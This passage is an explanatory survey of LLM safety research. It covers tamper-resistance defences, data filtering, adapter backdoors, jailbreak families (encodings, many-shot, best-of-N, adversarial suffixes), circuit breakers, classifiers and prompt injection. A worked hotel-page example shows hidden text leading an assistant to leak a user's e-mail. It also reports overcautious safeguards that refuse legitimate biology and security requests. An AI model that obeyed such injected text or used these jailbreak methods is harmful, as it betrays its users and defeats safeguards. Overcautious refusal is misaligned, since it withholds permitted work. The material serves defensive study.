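Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, because that would mean trying every possible attack. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the best-known method, approximates it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced TAR, which adds an inner loop to the ordinary training loop. The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for several steps. The outer loop measures how much more likely the fine-tuned copy is to give harmful answers than refusals, then adjusts the original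 weights so that the next attack will have less effect. A second loss keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 in chemical security and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. Most of these attacks broke earlier defences, while TAR withstood a wide range of them. They reported that TAR was less reliable against methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates not used in its training. They did not design it to stop jailbreaks.

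Later tests by other researchers have been much less favourable. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. They then applied each of seven defences, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a loss of capability.

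How well the defences worked depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues also tried a short fine-tuning attack in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Once tuned, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, both defences they tuned still left scores of at least 0.82. Such methods may therefore be more useful to a company that sells fine-tuning, which can limit how long customers train and reject data that is mostly harmful.

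An attacker might not need to fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) suppressed a model's refusal feature by editing its weights directly. They tested this attack on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: one with its ordinary safety training, one with TAR added, and one with SEAM added. SEAM is intended to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the edit on three sets of harmful requests.

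| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% to 85% | 5% to 97% | 7% to 97% |
| SEAM | 2% to 73% | 0% to 96% | 1% to 93% |
| TAR | 5% to 26% | 4% to 62% | 29% to 33% |

SEAM failed because of how it trains the model. It makes the weight changes that would teach harmful answers point in the opposite direction from those that preserve general ability, so fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers damages its general ability. An attacker who edits the weights directly avoids this damage because they don't fine-tune. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much. Kuo and colleagues elsewhere report an ASR for TAR of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for what seems to be the same search.

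These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. A single variant, chosen beforehand using other requests, still had an ASR of 58% against SEAM on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. Kuo and colleagues also tried supplying the opening words of a compliant answer, but this was much weaker than the edit on models of this size. When they added the weight edit to the attacks simulated in training, success rates fell by 10% to 20%.

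*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers a partial reply to such results. It argues that earlier defences failed because their simulated attacks were too short, and introduces a method called PATCHER with simulated attacks of 300 steps. Long simulations are expensive, so PATCHER saves the change in weights that each one produces, δ, and reuses it for many steps of defensive training. It minimises

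α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

where L is now the loss on safe responses. The first term keeps the model safe after the simulated attack, the second keeps it safe beforehand, and α sets the balance. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training, or 1.55 hours when the attack and the defence ran in parallel on separate processors.

The test attack fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of harmful examples and maths problems. Afterwards, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2% with PATCHER, 56.0% with ordinary safety training and 91.2% with TAR. Much of the gain came from longer simulations. The defence was weak with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and then levelled off.

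PATCHER was less effective when the attacker's data differed from the data in the simulation. With harmful examples from a second source, the ASR was 37.1% instead of 70.4%, and with examples from a third it was 71.4% instead of 76.1%. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more data. Scaling the simulation helps, but a developer has to guess what the attack will be, and the attacker can search for whatever the developer left out. No results yet show that PATCHER can withstand a search like TamperBench's.

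### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Refusal training is meant to keep people from reaching harmful knowledge, but it leaves that knowledge in the model. Developers can instead remove the relevant documents before pretraining, so that the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon, using benign questions about related science as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

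The data filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for words on a list of technical terms, and a small classifier then judged the content of any document with at least two of them. Over 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version discarded every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining data, including much harmless biology.

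O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on the biology questions. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of material the filter had removed, over ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

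This is the strongest published result for a model-level defence against fine-tuning, but the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. Casper and colleagues doubt that resistance to thousands of steps is a meaningful barrier when an attack may cost only tens of dollars. Obtaining enough suitable text may be harder for an attacker, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

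Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the abstract in the prompt.

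If a search tool can retrieve information for a model, the person using the model can find it too, which limits the extra help the model provides. But the benefit also depends on who is searching. Experts search more effectively than novices, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models that lack background knowledge are also worse at finding and combining sources.

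Removing only some of the hazardous material from the training data may achieve little. OpenAI reduced several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss performed about the same in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Filtering also seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is especially difficult in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, acknowledge the difficulty with dual-use information but still consider filtering safer than relying on today's post-training safeguards.

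Rathi and Radford found that filtering an unwanted subject out of the training data reduced performance on it more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants when they trained it to model genomes. When the protein study began, no one had tested how well such filtered models resist fine-tuning.

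In addition to filtering the training data, a developer can train the model against the unwanted knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that raised the model's loss on medical text, which stood in for dangerous material. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. Teaching false information has worked less well. When O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberate errors about biological threats, they found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the documents often improved the models' scores on the biology questions.

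### Adapters and models from strangers

Open weights also create risks for people who never tamper with them. A company may download a base model from one developer, a fine-tuned version from another and an adapter from a third. Casper and colleagues warn that these long supply chains make it easier for a contributor to introduce a backdoor or other harmful behaviour, and harder to establish who is responsible. An adapter can bring in a backdoor even if the company has good reason to trust the base model.

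Testing each component separately is not enough. If a company merges two adapters into a model, a layer computes

(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x

Testing the model with one adapter at a time never runs the calculation that uses both. The effects of two adapters don't simply add up over many layers, so two that pass separately could behave badly together. The company should test the exact combination it will deploy, after any merging or quantisation, though even those tests can miss a backdoor.

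Records of where a model came from can narrow the search. A digital signature shows that nobody has altered a file since its publisher signed it, but not that the publisher was honest. Casper and colleagues describe methods that compare weights to work out which models descend from which, and cryptographic proofs that a developer followed a stated training process. Such a proof would not show that the training data was clean. Hosting websites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, and open models are hard to track once they spread, so counting the malicious adapters in circulation would be difficult.

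### Attacking a private model through its public base

When a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result private, anyone can still study the base model, which is where most of the private model came from. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested how much this helps an attacker who knows which base the company used but can't query the private model while preparing the attack.

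Researchers fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five tasks to produce the private targets. They then developed jailbreaks on the public models and measured the share that worked on both the public model and the private one. For a standard automated search on the public model, this share averaged only 9.4% to 39.6%, depending on the public model. This was often no better than the best method that didn't use the public model.

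Knowing the base model gave attackers a large advantage when they used a method designed to exploit it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the public model on several other tasks and recorded which jailbreaks still worked. Activations in the public model could predict which ones would. For Llama-2-7B, a linear probe was right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even for a task it had not been trained on. When the researchers used these predictions to guide the search for jailbreaks, the average success rate rose to between 62.6% and 89.0%. On all eight base models, this was higher than the standard search achieved with full access to the private model's weights.

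Their explanation is that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal structure in place, including the features that separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Part of the success may simply be because two of the five tasks used the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, which weaken refusals by themselves. The public models also date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Even so, a company can't assume that keeping its own weights secret protects a model built on public ones. It should test the tuned model with jailbreaks developed on the base model.

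### Testing the worst case before release

Most developers of open-weight models have not reported how their models behave after tampering, but OpenAI did so for gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

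The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. Because an attacker might also teach the model new skills, they then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was a single point ahead. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The cybersecurity version hardly improved. Like o3, it failed every exercise in simulated computer networks unless it received hints.

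OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work. The group concluded that the tuned models did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI then released the weights.

The tests could have underestimated a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and limited specialist data, and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The cybersecurity result is also now a poor guide to newer models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release openly, had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months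 behind the frontier.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in three ways before releasing them, according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It ran internal tests, which included harmful and harmless prompts in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. Finally, it fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and ran its tests of dangerous knowledge and skills on them.

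The tuned versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and Thinking Machines concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. Its account gives no scores. It also describes training the models to comply, but not the specialist training that OpenAI carried out, so the result is weaker evidence of what an attacker with good data and a large budget could do. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists how risk grows with an attacker's time, data and effort as an open problem.

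### Marginal and absolute risk

Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk, the difference between what an attacker can do with the new model and what they could do without it. An attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from another, so withholding the new one would prevent little harm. It would also deprive people who could benefit from the model. Tse and colleagues point to hospitals and other organisations that need to keep sensitive data on their own premises, speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, and safety researchers who need to examine a model's internal activations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also notes that even heavily protected closed models remain open to jailbreaks.

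The main objection is that small differences accumulate. Suppose a developer may release any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best open one on a test of dangerous capability. Six releases, each 4 points above the last, would all pass, and the sixth would be 24 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also considering absolute risk. A test score may also not reflect how easy a model is to run or adapt. Thinking Machines says that finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier is "important but not sufficient", and that it also considered accessibility and ease of customisation.

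Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training but tested rival open models without it, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals. This error is on the safer side because it made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. A developer that tested its own model less thoroughly than its competitors' could make its model look safer by comparison than it is.

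Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for a model well below any dangerous level, but a poor one for a model near that level, because the existence of one dangerous model would become a reason to release the next. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones because so few protections remain after release. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, first monitored API use, then hosted fine-tuning, and finally open weights. A developer can reverse every stage except the last. The company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what would make it stop.

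## How do prompts get a model to do what it was trained to refuse?

Most attackers can control only a model's prompt, not its weights. That is often enough, because safety training makes refusals more likely without removing the model's ability to answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes refusal less likely.

### Two explanations from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that researchers still use: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

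Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two aims. For example, the user might ask for a reply that opens with an enthusiastic phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it is harmless by itself, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. When Wei and colleagues replaced the enthusiastic phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another of their attacks set style rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals. This attack failed on every request when they reversed the rules, so its success depended on the content of the rules and not just on the prompt being long or odd.

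Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may understand an encoding, a rare language or an unusual format that did not appear in its safety training. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a common encoding that turns text into letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered requests that it refused in plain English.

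Attacks based on these two ideas got models to answer all 32 harmful requests in a set adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, even an inaccurate one, and the models they tested are long outdated.

They also predicted that making models larger would not solve the problem. A larger model still has competing objectives, and it understands more kinds of input that safety training may not cover. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports this prediction. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts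 into its defences.

The evidence for the two explanations is less direct. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination lies outside what safety training covered. But a combined attack may also contain more instructions that conflict with refusing, so its success would fit either explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for particular failures as still poorly understood.

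### The main families of jailbreak

Persuasion changes the apparent purpose of a request. A user may claim to be a teacher or a researcher, which gives the model a reason to help. In role-play, the user describes a character who would answer and asks the model to write that character's lines. Developers can train a model to resist a well-known character, but false claims about purpose are harder to resist because a real teacher and an impostor can type the same words, and no training can teach a model to tell identical messages apart.

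Gradual escalation spreads a request over several messages. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described an automated version in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The conversation begins with a harmless question, and each later message asks for slightly more, often by referring to the model's last answer. Earlier replies stay in the input, so the model is continuing a conversation in which it has already been helping.

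Attackers can also fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is normally a useful ability. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the loss on a harmful answer falls predictably with the number of examples, n. Apart from a constant, it follows

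loss ≈ C × n^(−α)

Ordinary safety training raised C but barely changed α. If α is 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs, so the training delays the attack without preventing it. The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and the amount of text that models accept has grown since then, leaving room for more examples.

Attackers can get past a model's refusals without any insight into the model. A program makes small random changes to a request, such as altering its capitalisation, and sends each version until one succeeds. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used up to 10,000 versions of each request and got harmful answers to 89% of requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method also works on images and audio. A model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 may therefore still eventually give a harmful answer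 if nobody limits the number of attempts.

Automated search is more systematic. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an influential version in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. For a harmful request x, the search looks for added text s that makes a compliant opening y₁, …, yₖ as probable as possible:

max over s of p(y₁, …, yₖ | x, s)

The negative logarithm of this probability is the supervised loss on the first k tokens. Harmful fine-tuning and prompt search both lower this loss, the first by changing the weights and the second by changing the prompt. The search targets only these tokens because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

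A prompt that gets past one model's refusals often works on other models. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar safety training, so refusal may depend on similar features in different models. Developers also train some models on another model's output. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview published in September 2026, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that also worked on frontier systems.

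### Adversarial training

A developer can use successful attacks as training data. In adversarial training, an attacker searches for prompts that defeat the model, and the developer trains the model to respond safely to them. The objective resembles the contest behind TAR, except that the simulated attacker changes the prompt instead of the weights:

min over θ of the average over x of [max over s of L(θ, x, s)]

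As before, θ is the set of weights and L is high when the model gives a harmful answer. Here too the developer can only approximate the inner maximum, so the model learns to resist the attacks the search finds and similar ones.

The attackers OpenAI uses are AI models, including one called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives the share of jailbreak attempts that each model refused without outside filters. GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier model, and GPT-6 Luna is a smaller, cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra.

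| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's attackers wrote these prompts to defeat its earlier models. But memorised attacks can't account for Astra's scores, because half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Even if all of Astra's failures on high-risk biology were in that half, it would have refused 94.6% of those prompts. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives 83%. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach over several messages.

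Resistance gained this way can also lead a model to refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones overall, but in its own biology tests, false refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2% of harmless requests. SecureBio tested the model together with its outside filters and found a larger increase, from 1% to 4.7%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 66.2% to 82.9%. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's improvement may come from a broader tendency to refuse.

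Another form of adversarial training attacks the model's internal activations, as BEEAR does to remove backdoors. This can prepare the model for internal states that no known prompt produces. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) reported better resistance than a leading prompt-based method, with far less computing. But some of the simulated states may be impossible for any prompt to produce, and training against those makes the model somewhat less useful in exchange for protection it doesn't need.

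### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers interfere with a harmful answer while the model is producing it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. During training, they compare the model's current activations, h, with those of the original model, h₀, on the same text. The loss has two parts:

- on harmful text, max(0, cos(h, h₀))
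- on harmless text, ‖h − h₀‖

Training starts with h equal to h₀, so the first part, their cosine similarity, begins at 1. Reducing it pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. The second part keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. If a jailbreak gets the trained model to start a harmful answer, the answer usually turns into nonsense.

This approach doesn't require examples of every jailbreak, because different prompts that produce the same harmful answer should lead to similar activations. The average attack success rate (ASR) across a range of attacks fell from about 77% to 10% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38% to 4% in Llama 3 8B. False refusals rose by a few percentage points.

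People were much better than those automated attacks at getting past the defence. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers hold multi-turn conversations with defended models, including ones with circuit breakers. The testers' ASR was above 70% on a standard set of harmful requests, while single-message automated attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time. Circuit breakers also depend on detecting harmful content, so a series of innocent questions may never produce the activations that trigger them, even if the answers are harmful when combined.

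### Reasoning about written rules

Ordinary safety training shows a model which requests to refuse and leaves it to infer the rules, whereas OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches the rules directly (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024). A model first receives the relevant safety policy with each request and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another model, which can also see the policy, selects the best examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with a grader that checks the model's answers against the policy.

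The trained model reasons about the request at length before it starts its answer. This should help with mismatched generalisation, because a model that decodes a message in its reasoning can apply the rule to the decoded text. It should also reduce false refusals, since the model can check whether a request that sounds dangerous actually breaks a rule. Guan and colleagues reported both benefits for OpenAI's o1 model compared with GPT-4o. The reasoning requires extra computation.

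Reasoning before answering has not been enough by itself to make models refuse harmful prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons before it answers, but it refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in OpenAI's test. Although those prompts were unusually hard, Astra refused nearly all of them after further adversarial training.

### Classifiers outside the model

All these defences change the model's weights. A company that hosts its model can also run separate classifiers that check the user's messages and the model's replies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same meaning can appear in many forms, so filters that look for forbidden words are a poor choice. More capable classifiers judge the meaning of a whole exchange.

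Anthropic published the best-known results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. One classifier checked the input, and another scored the output as the model wrote it and could stop a reply partway through. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7%.

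A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduced both refusals of harmless requests and the compute required. It checks all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. The paper reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. At that rate, a million harmless requests would lead to roughly 500 refusals, compared with about 3,800 additional refusals under the 2025 system.

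The 2025 and 2026 figures cover all of a company's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. The false refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra cover harmless biology requests, which are much harder to tell from harmful ones. The difference between these figures therefore doesn't show that classifiers are more precise than trained refusals. People who work in a protected subject can get far more refusals than the average user.

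Anthropic's account of its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, shows how much safeguards can restrict legitimate users. The model's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block both clearly malicious uses and risky ones that are also part of a security professional's normal work, such as writing exploits. Anthropic also set a wide "safety margin", which blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Requests that trigger the classifiers go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed only about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking ability. Anthropic uses the same approach in biology and says it accepts the burden on legitimate users because misuse could be catastrophic. It later relaxed the cybersecurity rules a little, and Fable 5.1 lets users search for vulnerabilities in some cases where Fable 5 did not.

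Companies can refuse fewer legitimate requests by checking who is asking. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a version of its service with fewer restrictions. It tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of cases with standard access and 92% with vetted access. Vetting also helps tell the nurse from the impostor, since the company can verify a person's identity even when it can't judge the message.

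A company can update a classifier quickly without retraining the main model. Classifiers can also use more than text. OpenAI's newest ones monitor the model's activations, which circuit breakers also respond to, and pause the reply while a second check decides whether it is harmful. But classifiers cover only the subjects that a company builds them for. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a safety mechanism needs to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a simpler one will miss things that the model can interpret.

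Refusals and classifiers work best together if they fail on different attacks. If each misses 5% of jailbreaks and their failures are independent, only 0.25% get past both (0.05 × 0.05). If the same attacks defeat both, 5% still get through. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. A determined attacker will still look for prompts that defeat both, so the real figure is probably higher than 0.25%.

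### How well do current models resist?

The most serious jailbreaks are universal, meaning they work on many different harmful requests to the same model. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found at least one in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

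Breaking the best-defended systems now takes much more effort than it used to. The institute's experts tested two leading models, released six months apart, for biological misuse. They broke the earlier model in 10 minutes using a method that was already public, but needed over seven hours and a new attack to break the later one.

These times are a rough guide to how long a criminal would need. Testers often have help that outsiders don't. When the institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, the company shared its internal policies, its safety monitors' reasoning, and versions of its models with some protections removed. An outsider would probably take longer. But only one person has to find a universal jailbreak, and others can copy it in minutes if it becomes public.

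Universal jailbreaks continued to appear in 2026. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds them even in the best-defended systems. Its experts also found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently in the same test. In June a jailbreak led to a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

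Leading companies' models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimated what it would cost to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. Sol refused few of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's own test when it ran without outside filters, so much of its protection must have come from the classifiers around it. OpenAI says it had improved those classifiers significantly for that generation.

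GPT-6 Astra combines such classifiers with a much more resistant model. Four private companies tested its safeguards before release and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. However, OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the company's internal policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI added protections against them but expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind. The evidence so far suggests that breaking the best systems takes skilled people many hours or a great deal of computing, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

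Protection is strongest against biological misuse. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave a typical example in his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). A jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Companies have invested most in preventing biological misuse, and the institute suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses are easier to protect. Cybersecurity, where attack and defence overlap, is harder. Some systems answer certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

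A jailbreak also matters less if the answer is available elsewhere. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would receive the lowest rating today because every scanner detects it.

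## Why do models obey instructions hidden in what they read?

The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, seeking an answer the developer has forbidden, but the victim in a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone else has put instructions into a web page, an e-mail or a file, and the model follows them while working for the user.

Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't prepare a model for hidden instructions, which can ask for actions that are harmless in themselves. Assistants forward e-mails and open links all day because their users ask them to. These actions become attacks only when the wrong person asks for them, so the model has to judge where an instruction came from as well as what it says.

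Security researchers also describe "direct" injection, where users type the hostile text themselves. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer who tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. This attack harms the business that runs the chatbot. Indirect injection, where the text comes from a third party, is usually more dangerous because the attacker can use whatever access the user has given the assistant.

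### One sequence with several authors

The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Wallace and colleagues compare this to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode, with the operating system's full control of the machine. A processor normally restricts what ordinary programs can do, but a language model has no such mechanism. Only its training determines whether it obeys a line from a web page or treats it as something to report.

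Some of that training probably makes the problem worse. In supervised fine-tuning, the example responses usually carry out the request, so the model learns that compliance follows an instruction. Models are also poor at tracking who is speaking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes research in which models inferred the speaker from a passage's form instead of its true origin. A model may therefore treat a paragraph on a web page that looks like a user's message as if the user had written it.

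A developer could train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document. This is the right behaviour for a narrow task such as summarising, but it would often be wrong for an agent, because a user may ask the agent to follow the installation steps in a manual or deal with an e-mail from a colleague who wants a file. The agent must then carry out instructions from the document, and the text alone doesn't show which of them the user would approve.

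### How a web page can misuse a tool

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to find a hotel near a conference. The assistant can search the web, read her e-mail and send messages for her. Its software gives the model the developer's rules, a list of tools and Ana's request. The model writes a search command, and the software runs it and returns the text of several hotel pages.

One page contains a paragraph in white type on a white background. Ana would never notice it, but the software extracts it like any other text. The paragraph tells AI assistants to send the guest's recent e-mails to a certain address. The model now calculates

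p(next action | developer's rules, Ana's request, hotel pages)

Without the paragraph, the probability of opening her inbox at this point was practically zero. With it, the probability might be 3%.

In most runs, the model carries on comparing prices, but in some it writes a command to read Ana's inbox. The mail program accepts the command because Ana gave the assistant permission to read her mail, and nothing distinguishes this command from one she wanted. The messages become part of the sequence, and the model's next command sends them to the attacker. The assistant then recommends a hotel, and Ana sees nothing unusual.

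A 3% chance of success is enough for an attacker who can leave the page online and wait. If 100 similar assistants read the page, about three would leak their users' mail.

Better training might have led the model to treat the paragraph as just another part of the page. The software could also have blocked outgoing messages once the assistant had read a stranger's text, or asked Ana to approve the e-mail. A block works even when the model has been fooled, but it would also stop the assistant from writing to a hotel for Ana.

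### From pranks to stolen e-mail

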